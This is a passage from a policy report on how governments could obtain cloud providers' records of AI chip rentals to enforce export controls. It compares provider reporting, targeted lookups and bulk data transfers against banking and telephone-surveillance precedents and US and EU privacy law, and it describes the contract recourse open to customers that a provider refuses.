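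A cloud agency should find it much easier to give feedback than FinCEN does, because FinCEN relies on hundreds of agencies to say what they did with a SAR. An agency that handled the reports itself could tell the company whether each one was useful, useless or already known. There is some evidence that companies respond to feedback. NCMEC publicly named 12 companies whose reports mostly lacked enough information to show where the offense took place, and said that three of them, including Amazon's AI services, had improved significantly in early 2026. NCMEC had also been contacting companies privately, so publicity may not be the only cause of the improvement.

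Penalizing poor-quality reports is trickier. If the agency fined a provider whenever a reported customer turned out to be harmless, the provider would keep quiet about doubtful customers, the ones officials most want to hear about. A fine for leaving out facts that the provider has, such as the owner's name or the number of chips, would not have this effect. Takáts's reporting fee would discourage weak reports, and it becomes more attractive as software makes reports cheaper to write. But it would also discourage some good reports, and it might burden a small operator more than Amazon.

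The number of categories matters because each new one brings its own weak reports and needs its own specialists to read them. In 2024 Congress extended the duty to report to child sex trafficking. Online platforms submitted 8,480 reports of it in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). NCMEC considers the new figure more realistic, and it may well be, but the police still had to handle about twelve times as many reports within two years. If a cloud rule made providers report every red flag for hacking, as the Commerce Department considered in 2024, the reports on a handful of suspected front companies would be mixed in with thousands about stolen credit cards. Separate channels for hacking and for large-scale chip rental would prevent that.

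### Whether the comparison with banking holds

Most of the trouble with SARs comes from their volume, and few customers rent large amounts of compute. Renting 1,000 H100s for a year costs about $17.5 million at $2 per chip per hour, and probably no more than a few thousand customers worldwide do so. If there are 2,000 such customers, 20 of them fronts for barred companies, and providers' checks are as accurate as in the earlier example, the checks would flag 18 fronts and about 20 harmless customers. Nearly half the reports would therefore be correct.

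Both assumptions are generous. Provider checks would probably catch far fewer than 90 percent of competent fronts, whose papers are in order and whose chips do ordinary work, and there might be two fronts rather than 20. Even so, the agency would have only about 20 false reports to examine, and an official could telephone the provider about each one. An agency can tolerate a low share of true reports when the total is small, so the base-rate problem is much less serious here than it is for banks.

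Hacking is closer to the banking case, or worse. Attackers use many cheap accounts and abandon them quickly, and an attack would usually be over before a 30-day filing deadline. Routine reports on suspicious small accounts would mostly reach the agency too late to warn of an attack, though police might find them useful as records afterwards.

Among large customers, the bigger danger may be that providers report too little. A bank with millions of customers loses almost nothing if one of them finds out about a SAR and leaves. A neocloud with 30 customers may depend on two or three of them for most of its revenue, and a customer questioned by officials could guess who had reported it. Takáts's model leaves out this risk and counts only the effort of filing a report. A neocloud that also risks losing the customer needs a larger fine before it will report anything, which raises both ends of his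 range. An objective trigger deals with this better than a larger fine, because a provider that has to report every customer above 1,000 chips isn't accusing any of them.

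## Targeted government lookups compared with bulk transfer of customer data

An agency that relies on providers' reports learns only about customers who looked suspicious or crossed a threshold. To assess other customers, it needs their records. It can send providers the names of companies it already suspects (a lookup request), or obtain customer records in bulk and search them itself (a bulk transfer). American agencies have tried both, with records of bank accounts and telephone calls.

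### Lookups at banks

Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed weeks after the September 2001 attacks, lets investigators ask thousands of banks at once whether they have dealt with a suspect. The procedure appears in eCFR's *Information sharing between government agencies and financial institutions*, the online text of the regulation, and in FinCEN's *Supporting Statement*, which estimates the program's burden:

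1. An agency investigating terrorism or money laundering sends FinCEN the names. Federal, state, local and some foreign police can do this, and FinCEN can ask on behalf of the Treasury.
2. The agency certifies that it reasonably suspects each person or company on credible evidence. It adds details such as a date of birth, so that banks can tell similar names apart. In a money laundering case it must also certify that the matter is significant and that ordinary methods failed to find the information.
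3. Every two weeks, FinCEN posts the names on a secure website and notifies the banks.
4. Each bank searches for accounts held in the past 12 months and transactions in the past six. It has two weeks to report a match, and does not reply if it finds none.

FinCEN mostly relies on the requesting agency's assurances, and no judge reviews the request. But a match provides little information, because in practice a bank only ticks a box beside the name, although the regulation allows FinCEN to require account numbers, transaction dates and the customer's identifying details. FinCEN (2025) describes banks' answers as leads and says investigators still need a subpoena or other legal process to obtain documents.

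According to FinCEN, 114 agencies made 1,065 requests about 6,883 people and companies in fiscal year 2025, and the 13,887 participating institutions gave 64,259 positive responses, or about nine for each name. If every institution searched for every name, about one search in 1,500 found a match.

How much the matches helped is harder to determine. An older FinCEN fact sheet reported an average of 8.2 newly identified accounts per request, but investigators had given feedback on only 47 percent of requests. More recently, investigators used section 314(a) in 14 of the 37 cases nominated for FinCEN's law enforcement awards. Those cases were nominated because they succeeded, but they show that investigators find lookups useful in some large cases.

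Investigators are also using targeted lookups more, perhaps partly because they cost the government little. ABA Banking Journal's *Terrorism and money laundering aggregates published* (2025) reported 7,948 requests from late 2002 to June 2025, and by mid-September 2026 there had been 9,403. FinCEN estimates that lookups cost banks $67.5 million a year and the government $1.1 million. The banks' figure assumes 580 names a year at four minutes each, but FinCEN counted nearly twelve times as many names in fiscal year 2025. The true cost is probably higher, although the estimate uses three-year averages and some requests may go to only a few banks.

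### Bulk records of cash and telephone calls

Currency transaction reports are a bulk transfer covering one class of transactions. Banks must file one when a customer's cash transactions in a day total more than $10,000. Banks and other businesses filed about 56,000 of these reports a day in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025). More than 12,000 officials could search them, along with SARs and other filings.

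Two thirds of the criminal investigations that the IRS opened in fiscal year 2025 had a cash report on the main subject, but only about 1 percent began with one. As with SARs, investigators therefore mostly consult cash reports in investigations that began some other way. According to the IRS, most of the investigations with a cash report had at least one in which a bank had added up several transactions from the same day.

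A bank can add up only the deposits that a customer makes with it. If someone deposits $6,000 at each of four banks, each deposit falls below the reporting threshold and no bank has to file a cash report. Officials who search the pooled reports therefore find no evidence that the money was split.

Until November 2015, American phone companies gave the National Security Agency (NSA) daily records of a large share of the country's calls. The records included the numbers, time and length of each call, but not what anyone said. Analysts could search only for numbers with a suspected link to terrorism, and could then examine the call records of those numbers' contacts.

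Officials disagreed about how useful the program was. A review group appointed by President Obama found in 2013 that it was "not essential to preventing attacks", according to the Cato Institute, which opposed the program. When the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reviewed the program in 2014, its members split three to two on key findings about the program's value, according to the *Statement of Board Members Aditya Bamzai and Jane Nitze*.

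Congress replaced the bulk transfer with a kind of lookup in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015. The phone companies kept the records, and the NSA needed a court's approval for each number it asked about. It then received the call records of that number and of every number in contact with it. Including those contacts greatly increased the number of records collected. In 2017 the NSA collected about 534 million call records, including duplicates, from 40 targets.

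Some companies also sent records that the NSA had no right to receive. The agency could not separate them from the rest, so in 2018 it began deleting all the records it had collected since 2015. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reported in 2020 that the errors had kept recurring despite considerable effort to fix them, and that the program had cost more than $100 million over three years. The NSA had written 15 intelligence reports from the records. Only two gave the FBI information it did not already have, and one of those led to a new investigation. The NSA had stopped using the program by 2019.

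This is a poor result, but it does not show that lookups in general are useless, because terrorists may have moved to encrypted apps, which leave no ordinary call records. The extra step is a clearer warning for cloud lookups. If officials asked for the accounts of a suspect company and every customer with the same registered address, the results could include all the clients of a firm that provides addresses to thousands of companies.

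### Applying the two designs to the cloud

If officials sent 200 names a year to each of the 209 companies in the ClusterMAX survey of businesses that rent out AI chips, the companies would have to run 41,800 searches. At four minutes each, the searches would take about 2,800 hours in total, or about 13 hours per company.

Four minutes is optimistic for some customers. Banks can search quickly because they must by law collect verified names, addresses and identity numbers. Even so, several commenters told FinCEN that its requests lacked the details needed to rule out false matches. Cloud companies often know much less about small accounts. Large customers sign contracts and are easier to find, but a provider that has not recorded their beneficial owners would miss a company that the suspect owns through a subsidiary.

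The legal test would also have to change. Section 314(a) requires suspicion of terrorism or money laundering, while a Chinese company that openly rents 700 H100s in Malaysia may not be breaking any law. A cloud version could require credible evidence that a customer is evading export controls or is a front for a company that BIS has restricted.

The size of a bulk transfer depends on what providers send. The table's figures are based on the assumptions that a monthly record of one customer's identity, chips and hours takes up 500 bytes, and that each name in a lookup appears in two providers' records.

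| What the agency receives | Assumption | Data per year |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to lookups | 200 names | 0.2 megabytes |
| Monthly records of customers with at least 1,000 chips | 2,000 customers | 12 megabytes |
| Monthly records of all customers | 10 million customers | 60 gigabytes |
| Nine chip counters, read once a second | 1 million chips | 1,100 terabytes |

A year of billing records for every customer would fit on a memory stick, so storage is no obstacle to bulk transfer unless officials also want counter readings.

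A lookup can establish where a known company rents chips and, if providers include the amounts, how many it rents in total, but it cannot find a company that nobody suspects. Suppose a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected data centers. Each data center supplies about 11 million TPP, just under BIS's limit of 12 million, so it has no reason to report anything. An agency with every provider's billing records would see 3,500 chips under one registration number.

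However, the rentals might not be a violation. BIS adds up chips only across linked data centers, so officials who wanted to stop the rentals would probably have to send "is informed" letters. Pooling would also fail if the Chinese parent rented through five subsidiaries, unless the records named the parent.

Bulk records also let officials who learn today that a company was a front two years ago trace what it rented then. With targeted lookups, they can do this only if the providers have kept their records.

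### Designs in between

The simplest compromise is to report only customers above a compute threshold. This exempts nearly everyone else, but like the cash reports, it misses customers who split their activity to stay below the threshold. If officials are worried about a customer with 3,000 chips, and providers report anyone renting 1,000 or more, the customer can avoid being reported by renting 750 from each of four providers. If the threshold is 250, the customer needs 13 providers.

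The protection this gives depends on what the customer is doing. Training one model across 13 sites is slow and difficult. Splitting the work of running a finished model is easy, because each site can answer different users without communicating with the others. A threshold that catches large training runs could therefore miss a Chinese company that rents the same number of chips to serve a chatbot. Officials could narrow that gap by setting the reporting threshold far below the amount that worries them.

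Providers could also replace customers' names with codes, so that officials can add up the chips without knowing whose they are:

1. An independent body gives all providers the same secret key.
2. Each provider combines the key with a customer's company registration number, using a formula that nobody can reverse without the key. The same company gets the same code everywhere.
3. Providers send the agency the codes with chip types, numbers and hours.
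4. If a code's total passes a set limit, the agency asks the independent body for permission to open the record, and the providers then reveal the name.

The agency could look up a suspect by giving its registration number to the independent body, which would return the code. This would reveal customers who split their rentals among providers while hiding most customers' names. But if any provider leaked the key, anyone could run public company registers through the formula and expose the whole database. Codes also protect the largest customers poorly, because few companies rent 50,000 chips and many of them announce it. Private set intersection would hide names better but, in its basic form, does not add up the chips each customer rents.

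An agency could also leave the records with providers and ask them to search by pattern instead of by name. It might ask for every customer that has had an account for less than six months, rents more than 500 advanced chips and will not identify its owners. Each provider would run the query and return only the matches. Unlike an ordinary lookup, this could find a front company that officials had never heard of. It would not reveal a customer splitting its computing among providers unless the answers included codes that let the agency link the accounts and add up their usage.

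The NSA's trouble with phone companies suggests that queries run by providers need careful testing. One cloud company might count the chips a customer has reserved, while another counts the chips the customer has used. The agency could require a standard format and test each query on made-up accounts before relying on the results.

Providers might also find split orders by exchanging information with each other. Section 314(b) of the same act allows banks to exchange information voluntarily, and more than 65,000 SARs mentioned such exchanges in fiscal year 2025, or about 1.4 percent of the total. A cloud version would keep records away from the government, but competitors would have to tell each other who their customers are, which few would want to do. Whether American or European law permits any of these designs is a separate question.

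### Theft, new uses and tipping off

A database of every large cloud customer would be valuable to foreign spies and competitors. It would show when an AI developer began its next big training run and which companies a government was watching. The American government has lost sensitive records before. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen the background checks of 21.5 million people from the Office of Personnel Management. In 2020 journalists published stories based on more than 2,100 leaked suspicious activity reports (SARs).

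Records left with companies can also be stolen, as when the Salt Typhoon hackers took call records from American phone companies. But a bulk transfer adds another copy to steal without removing the provider's, and the new copy combines all providers' customers. Sending only monthly totals above a threshold and deleting them after a year or two would reduce the damage from a theft, though the deletion would also limit how far back officials could look.

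Governments also tend to find new uses for pooled data. FinCEN says officials may use answers to section 314(a) requests for criminal, tax or regulatory investigations and for intelligence. In fiscal year 2025, 464 agencies could search its wider database. Tax investigators and trade negotiators might have good reasons to want cloud records. A European company could reasonably worry that an agency which collected its records to find Chinese front companies would share them with officials who favor its American competitors.

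The use of targeted lookups can also drift from its original purpose, though more slowly than the use of bulk data. In the older fact sheet, 22 percent of section 314(a) requests concerned terrorism, the danger that led Congress to pass the act. In fiscal year 2025 the share was about 5 percent. The law always covered money laundering, so this was not misuse, but a tool that Congress created in an emergency became routine. An auditor can at least examine each lookup request and ask why the agency wanted that name. Searches of a pooled database can be checked in a similar way only if the agency logs them and someone outside the agency reads the log.

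The main drawback of lookups is that they reveal whom officials suspect. FinCEN lists 20,095 contacts at the institutions to which it sends suspects' names. Banks may not disclose a request, but the regulation lets them use it to decide whether to keep an account, and closing the account could alert the customer.

This problem could be worse in the cloud, where a provider may depend on the company it is asked about. Megaspeed's lender and largest customer, for example, was reportedly Alibaba. If officials had asked Megaspeed to look up Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary, they would have had to trust Megaspeed to keep the request secret. They could hide the suspect's name among those of harmless companies, but providers might then refuse to serve those companies. Officials could also leave out providers with close ties to the suspect, but they would risk missing the most important accounts.

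Officials can search records they already hold without tipping anyone off. Reports on large customers let them do this for the companies most relevant to export controls, so the agency would need to request lookups only for names missing from the reports. It could send these requests to a few providers at a time and ask each one to keep the account open for a fixed period.

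## Legal limits on handing customer data to government agencies

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids American cloud providers, with some exceptions, from volunteering customer records to government agencies, and officials can demand the records only through set procedures. The Constitution adds other limits, as does EU law for European customers. All of these rules restrict bulk transfers far more than requests about one named company.

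### Which providers the Stored Communications Act covers

The act applies to companies that offer the public an "electronic communication service", such as email, or a "remote computing service", which means computer storage or processing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stored Communications Act*, it now covers email, private Facebook messages, YouTube videos and the records those services generate. A company that rents out servers sells storage and processing, so it seems to fit the definition of remote computing better than YouTube does. But Congress wrote the definitions for the computers of 1986, and *Uncertainty in the Cloud*, an article by the law firm Carlton Fields, warned that doubts about cloud companies' status under the act exposed them to more demands for data.

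For the limits to apply, a service must also be open to the public. According to the Department of Justice's *Quick Reference Guide*, a non-public provider, such as a university that runs a cluster for its own staff, may give customer records to officials voluntarily. A neocloud that negotiates each of its thirty contracts individually could also claim to be non-public, but the claim is weak if it would serve any business that could pay.

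Under the U.S. Code's *Stored Wire and Electronic Communications and Transactional Records Access*, a covered provider may not knowingly give the contents of a customer's communications to anyone, and may not give "a record or other information pertaining to a subscriber" to a governmental entity. The ban on sharing records covers names, chip-hours and power readings. The ban on sharing contents probably protects code and training data, and perhaps a finished model, because it extends to material that a computer creates by processing what the customer sent.

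"Governmental entity" means an American federal, state or local body, so this act does not stop a provider from showing its customer list to a competitor or a chip seller, but it does bar showing the list to the Commerce Department. Providers could pool billing records to find customers who split orders among them, if antitrust law allowed it. If officials directed the pool closely, a court might treat it as part of the government, as an appeals court did with the center that receives reports of child abuse material.

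### Exceptions and compulsory process

A provider may voluntarily give a customer's records to the government if the customer consents. It could write consent into its contracts, which is probably the easiest way around the ban for large customers. But if a regulation forced every provider to demand consent, customers would have no real choice, and a court might not treat their agreement as consent.

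Providers may also disclose customer data when necessary to run the service or protect their own "rights or property". This lets them report a hacker who attacks the provider or pays with a stolen card. A front company that pays its bills on time threatens neither the provider's rights nor its property, unless the provider can argue that disclosure protects it from a penalty for serving that customer. Providers may also disclose data in emergencies that involve danger of death or serious injury, but rented chips would rarely cause one. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects the sharing of warnings about cyber threats while it remains in force.

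Otherwise officials have to compel the provider, and they must show more to obtain more revealing data:

- With a subpoena, an agency or grand jury can demand basic subscriber data without a judge's approval. The U.S. Code (2011) lists the customer's name and address, session times and durations, length of service, types of service used, network addresses and means of payment.
- With a court order, officials can obtain other records about the customer. They must give a judge "specific and articulable facts" showing reasonable grounds to believe that the records are relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation.
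- With a warrant, they can obtain the contents of the customer's files. A judge must first find probable cause to believe that the files contain evidence of a crime.

According to the U.S. Code, officials who obtain only records need not tell the customer. The Code's list of subscriber data does not include computing power. A customer's chip model is arguably a "type of service", and its hours of use resemble session times, but the number of chips fits neither category well. An agency that wants the number may need a court order, which requires a criminal investigation. This requirement excludes the ordinary case, in which officials want to know whether a customer is risky before anyone has broken a law.

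### Whether a regulation can override the act

The Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the 2024 proposal would violate the Stored Communications Act by requiring reports on foreign AI training without a subpoena. Earlier commenters had asked the Bureau of Industry and Security about European and Californian privacy law, and the Bureau answered only that the information it wanted was either unprotected or covered by an exemption.

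The government could reasonably argue that its broad powers to demand records cover cloud companies, because Congress would have said so if it had meant to exempt them. IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind the 2024 proposal, lets the president require any person to provide complete information about the transactions he may regulate. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is much newer than the 1986 act, lets the Commerce Department obtain records from anyone subject to export controls.

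On the other side, the 1986 act deals specifically with customer records at these companies, and courts usually let a specific statute prevail over a general one. None of the act's detailed exceptions mentions reports under emergency or export law. Congress had already written an exception for reports that other federal statutes and rules require in the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which restricts official access to bank records, so bank reports to FinCEN don't raise the same problem.

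The closest precedent is the NSA's collection of call records, which relied on a surveillance statute that the 1986 act did not list either. The surveillance court decided in 2008 that phone companies could comply anyway, but in 2014 the majority of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board concluded that the act forbade them to. Congress ended the program before the Supreme Court took up the question. The surveillance court had at least approved the collection, whereas collection under a Commerce regulation would not have a judge's approval.

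The government is on fairly firm legal ground when it uses export law to subpoena one suspect's subscriber data. It would need explicit authorization from Congress to be on similar ground in requiring providers to submit every foreign customer's records on an ongoing basis.

Foreign data centers covered by BIS's November rule mostly avoid the problem, since the act probably does not apply to a Malaysian operator in Malaysia. But an American company that runs a data center there may be voluntarily disclosing customer records if it names its customers in a license application, so getting their consent first would be safer.

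### Bank records, phone locations and the Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, even those Congress authorizes. Many of the rules on business records come from banking. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld laws requiring banks to keep records and report large cash transactions. The banks had a weak privacy claim because the government may check that companies obey the law. The depositors who sued had not shown that any of their transactions were large enough to report. Two justices who voted with the majority warned that much broader reporting would raise difficult questions.

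In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his checks and deposit slips, because he had given them to the bank voluntarily and taken the risk that it would pass them on. This reasoning, known as the third-party doctrine, would let an agency take almost anything a cloud provider records about its customers.

The Court narrowed the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). It held that police conduct a search when they obtain a week of a customer's location records from a phone company. Such records are far more revealing than checks, and people can hardly avoid creating them. The Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). After a robbery at a Virginia credit union, police used a warrant to make Google identify phones that had been nearby. Google produced data without names for 19 devices,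 then more detail on nine, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. The Court held that this was a search, although it covered only two hours. The vote was 6–3, with Justice Kagan writing for five of the six, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Justice Kagan compared location data to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when Google stores them. That comparison matters more to cloud customers than the ruling on phones because their code, training data and model weights are also documents on someone else's server. Officials would therefore almost certainly need a warrant to get them.

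Identity data is much closer to the checks in *Miller*. A customer gives the provider its name, owners and card number so that the provider can bill it, and *Chatrie* did not overrule *Miller*. The law is less clear on the internet addresses from which a person logs in. The 2024 proposal would have required providers to record each address with the date and time, and a few years of such records could show roughly where an employee had traveled. An internet address locates someone far less precisely than a phone does, but Google used internet addresses as one source for its location data.

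The provider itself creates records of chip-hours to calculate the bill. These records may reveal a company's plans, but not personal details such as someone's visits to a doctor, and companies have weaker privacy claims than individuals. Courts would probably treat the records like dialed phone numbers, which the Supreme Court left unprotected in 1979.

Workload metadata is the hardest customer data to classify. Customers do not knowingly give a provider the power readings of a training run, for example. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a city conducted a search when its electricity meters recorded household use every 15 minutes, because the readings could show what people were doing at home. The court found the search reasonable, partly because the city was not looking for crimes. Protection may be weaker for a data center, which is not a home and where the readings come from the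 provider's own machines. But an agency that wanted the readings to catch violators could not justify the search, as the city could, by showing that it was not looking for crimes.

Asking providers for every new customer with more than 500 chips resembles the police request to Google, since officials would not know whom they were looking for. The details of the request would matter only if the Constitution protects billing records, since otherwise no warrant is needed. In a separate opinion in *Chatrie*, Justice Jackson objected that police had chosen whose data to examine more closely without returning to a judge. The scheme that replaces customers' names with codes meets part of her objection, because an independent body has to agree before officials learn a name, but that body would not be a court.

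Providers also have rights. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to police on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. In 2019 a federal judge blocked a New York City law that would have made Airbnb and a competitor deliver data on all their hosts every month, holding that it was probably an unreasonable search of the companies' records. The Airbnb ruling is the strongest precedent against bulk transfer from cloud providers. *Shultz* supports such transfers only to the extent that the reports resemble reports of large cash transactions, which suggests that a duty to report customers with at least 1,000 chips would be easier to defend than a duty to report every customer.

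Foreign customers have the least constitutional protection. The Supreme Court held in 1990 that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from an American search. A Chinese company that stores its data in Virginia might have a better claim, but not a strong one. The Stored Communications Act can still protect it, since a federal appeals court applied that law to a foreign citizen's emails in 2011.

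### Data stored abroad and foreign surveillance

Microsoft once refused to give American investigators emails it stored in Ireland. Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide the case. American providers must now produce data in their "possession, custody, or control" wherever they store it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2018). The act extends existing legal demands to foreign data centers rather than creating a new kind, so officials still need a subpoena, order or warrant for the customer in question.

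Congress found that providers could face conflicting legal duties. If complying with a demand would break the law of a country that has a data-sharing agreement with the United States, the provider can ask the court to cancel or change the demand. For other countries, the provider has to rely on comity, the respect that courts show foreign laws, and American courts have often ordered companies to comply anyway.

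Intelligence agencies can also use section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States from American companies without an individual court order. The 2024 renewal extended the law to more companies with access to equipment that stores or transmits communications, which probably covers many data centers. Officials must choose targets, and there were about 350,000 in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Agencies could therefore use section 702 to get emails that reveal who controls a front company, but not a list of everyone who rents chips.

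Congress let FISA Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but orders already in effect continue until they expire. The surveillance court reportedly approved a year of collection in March 2026, so collection can probably continue until 17 March 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that providers must still obey directives issued under existing orders, and remain protected from lawsuits if they do.

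The House voted in April to renew Section 702 until 2029, but the Senate declined in June to take up the bill, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*. Some senators want to add the renewal to a larger bill, perhaps the annual defense bill, before the new Congress meets in January. The main dispute is whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans, a requirement that would not protect foreign customers.

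After March, unless Congress acts, officials will generally need an individual court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They could get an order for a company controlled by a Chinese military institute, but it would be harder to get one for an ordinary commercial company when the only ground for suspicion is the number of chips it rents.

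### European customers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about people, so it covers the names of a customer's directors, owners and staff but generally not the number of chip-hours a company uses. Under Article 6, a provider needs a legal basis to use personal data. A legal obligation is one such basis, but only if it comes from EU or member-state law, so an American regulation does not count. A provider complying with an American regulation would usually have to claim a legitimate interest, such as avoiding American penalties, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh it.

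Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's or agency's demand for personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. Without such an agreement, a provider may still comply if it has another ground for the transfer. The EU's data protection authorities expect the provider to satisfy both Article 6 and the rules on sending data abroad. The exceptions in those rules suit a single, important case. One applies only if the transfer is not repetitive and affects a limited number of people, so it could not cover monthly transfers.

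Article 32 of the EU Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, puts similar limits on non-personal data that cloud providers hold in the EU. Providers must try to prevent foreign governments from accessing this data where access would conflict with EU or national law, for example on trade secrets. If no international agreement covers a demand, they may comply only if it is specific, proportionate and open to review by a foreign court. They must hand over as little data as possible and must usually tell the customer first. It is unclear whether the article covers a provider's own billing records or only the data that customers store.

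Suppose an American provider rents 2,000 H100s in Frankfurt to a Munich robotics company. If the Commerce Department subpoenas records about that company, the CLOUD Act requires the provider to answer. European law might allow this if the demand is specific enough and the provider sends only what it covers. If Commerce instead requires monthly records on every foreign customer, the provider must either break an American rule or risk a GDPR fine of up to 4 percent of its worldwide revenue. Moving the records to a German subsidiary would not help if the American parent still controls them. Letting customers hold the encryption keys would protect their files, but the provider could still read its own billing records.

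BIS's November rule avoids most of this conflict because a data center can describe its ownership checks to the chip seller without naming customers. The conflict remains when BIS wants names, as it does for the remote users of H200 chips sent to China. The EU could remove it by requiring providers to report to a European authority and by agreeing with Washington on what that authority would share. The reporting requirement would give providers a legal obligation under Article 6.

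### Confidentiality after the transfer

An agency's duty to protect customer data depends on the law under which it collected the data. The Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to withhold license applications and related information from the public, unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. Congressional committees can still ask for it. IEEPA has no comparable rule, so the department would have to rely on the general exemptions from the Freedom of Information Act to withhold records collected under the 2024 proposal.

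One of those exemptions covers trade secrets and confidential business information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court decision, a company mainly has to show that it normally keeps the information private, and most cloud customers could show this about the size of their clusters. Another exemption covers classified information. Journalists therefore probably could not obtain a database of cloud customers unless it leaked.

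The law does much less to stop officials from sharing the data with each other. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, for federal employees to disclose business secrets without legal authorization, but an agency can often grant that authorization through its own regulations. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits exchanges of personal records but generally protects only citizens and permanent residents, not companies. If Congress wanted stricter limits, it could copy the law on tax returns, which lists who may receive them and for what purposes.

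The table assumes an American provider that serves the public, and no new statute.

| Data | Voluntary handover | Compelled lookup | Bulk transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, owners, payment details | Forbidden without consent or another exception | Subpoena for most subscriber data; **unsettled** for owners | **Unsettled**: depends on whether emergency or export law overrides the 1986 act |
| Login addresses and times | Same | Subpoena; **unsettled** whether individuals now have constitutional protection | **Unsettled**, with a stronger privacy objection |
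| Chip types, numbers and hours | Same | Subpoena for type and probably hours; **unsettled** for numbers | **Unsettled**, but easiest to defend above a high threshold |
| Power readings and chip counters | Same | Court order; **unsettled** whether a warrant is necessary | **Unsettled**, and hard to defend |
| Code, training data, model weights | Forbidden without consent or another exception | Warrant | Almost certainly unlawful |
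| Personal data under the GDPR | Needs an Article 6 basis and a ground for transfer | Possible in single cases; **unsettled** how often | Almost certainly unlawful without an agreement |
| Non-personal data held in the EU | Forbidden where it conflicts with EU or national law | Allowed if specific and open to court review | Unlawful without an agreement if Article 32 applies; **unsettled** for billing records |

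## What a refused customer can do

A customer refused by a cloud provider has little recourse beyond its contract, which the provider usually wrote. If the government refused it, the customer may have constitutional rights and formal ways to get off a list, but these are slow and help American customers much more than foreign ones.

### What provider contracts promise

A company that a provider refuses before signing a contract can do almost nothing about it. Businesses may generally choose their customers, and US law limits that choice mainly by forbidding discrimination. For example, a provider may refuse an American start-up because a Chinese state fund owns part of it, but not because its founder has Chinese ancestry.

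Existing customers have somewhat more protection. Under its standard agreement, last updated in June 2026, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can end any account for any reason with 30 days' notice. It can suspend an account as soon as it notifies the customer if it reasonably determines that the customer's use could expose AWS to liability, which would seem to include a suspected breach of export rules. It can also terminate immediately "to comply with the law or requests of governmental entities", so an official does not have to issue a formal order. After an immediate termination of this kind, the customer loses the usual 30 days to retrieve its files. The agreement does not require AWS to explain its decision or hear an appeal.

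Most disputes between AWS and its American customers go to arbitration. An arbitrator could order AWS to restore a customer's service, but AWS could then lawfully end it with 30 days' notice. The customer agreement rules out compensation for lost profits and caps other damages at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months.

AWS customers also promise that neither they nor anyone who owns or controls them is on an official list of restricted parties, including the Entity List. A listed company would therefore breach the contract by signing it, even if US law allowed the rental.

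Google Cloud offered more in its terms of October 2025. If a customer breaks its acceptable use rules, Google asks the customer to correct the violation and waits 24 hours before suspending the service. It can suspend immediately if it reasonably believes the law requires it to, but must then give its reasons on request, unless the law forbids that. According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, the owner of a suspended project receives an email explaining how to appeal, and Google marks the project for deletion after nine months.

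Appeals to Google can be slow. In December 2025 Khaled_m (2025), a customer, complained in *No response to an appeal for a suspension of project* that Google had not answered after eight days, although official guidance suggested two business days. ErikaB (2026), a Google community manager, acknowledged in *Navigating Google Cloud Project Suspensions and the Appeals Process* that appeals sometimes take up to three weeks, and warned that sending a second appeal can put a customer further back in the queue. An appeal has to state what caused the problem, how the customer fixed it and whether hackers were responsible. Those questions suit a company whose password was stolen, but a company that Google wrongly suspected of having a Chinese parent would have nothing to fix.

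Under its *Acceptable Use Policy*, the neocloud CoreWeave can suspend or terminate a customer in its "good faith discretion", even for an unintentional violation. Its *Terms of Service* provide no appeal, so a customer who objects has to sue in New York. If CoreWeave cancels a long-term order over a serious violation, it refunds the unused part but charges for the used part at the higher price that customers without a commitment pay.

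Suppose a customer paid $12 million for a year of chips that would have cost $20 million without a commitment, and CoreWeave cancels after six months. The unused half is worth $6 million, but the price of the first six months rises from $6 million to $10 million. Subtracting that $4 million increase leaves a refund of $2 million. On a stricter reading of the clause, the whole $10 million counts against the refund and the customer gets nothing. Customers who rent thousands of chips usually negotiate their own contracts and may get better terms.

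Going to court can also work for large customers. In July 2025 Microsoft, which promises in its standard terms to give notice before most suspensions, suspended its services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner. Russia's Rosneft owns 49.13 percent of Nayara, and the EU had just sanctioned the refiner, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, which notified Microsoft on 28 July, as Thyagarajan reported in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*. By Nayara's account, in WorldECR (2025), Microsoft restored the services two days later, before the hearing. Nayara withdrew the case, so the court never decided whether Microsoft had been entitled to suspend the services. A start-up renting 200 chips from a foreign provider probably could not have gone to court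 as quickly.

### Constitutional rights against a private company

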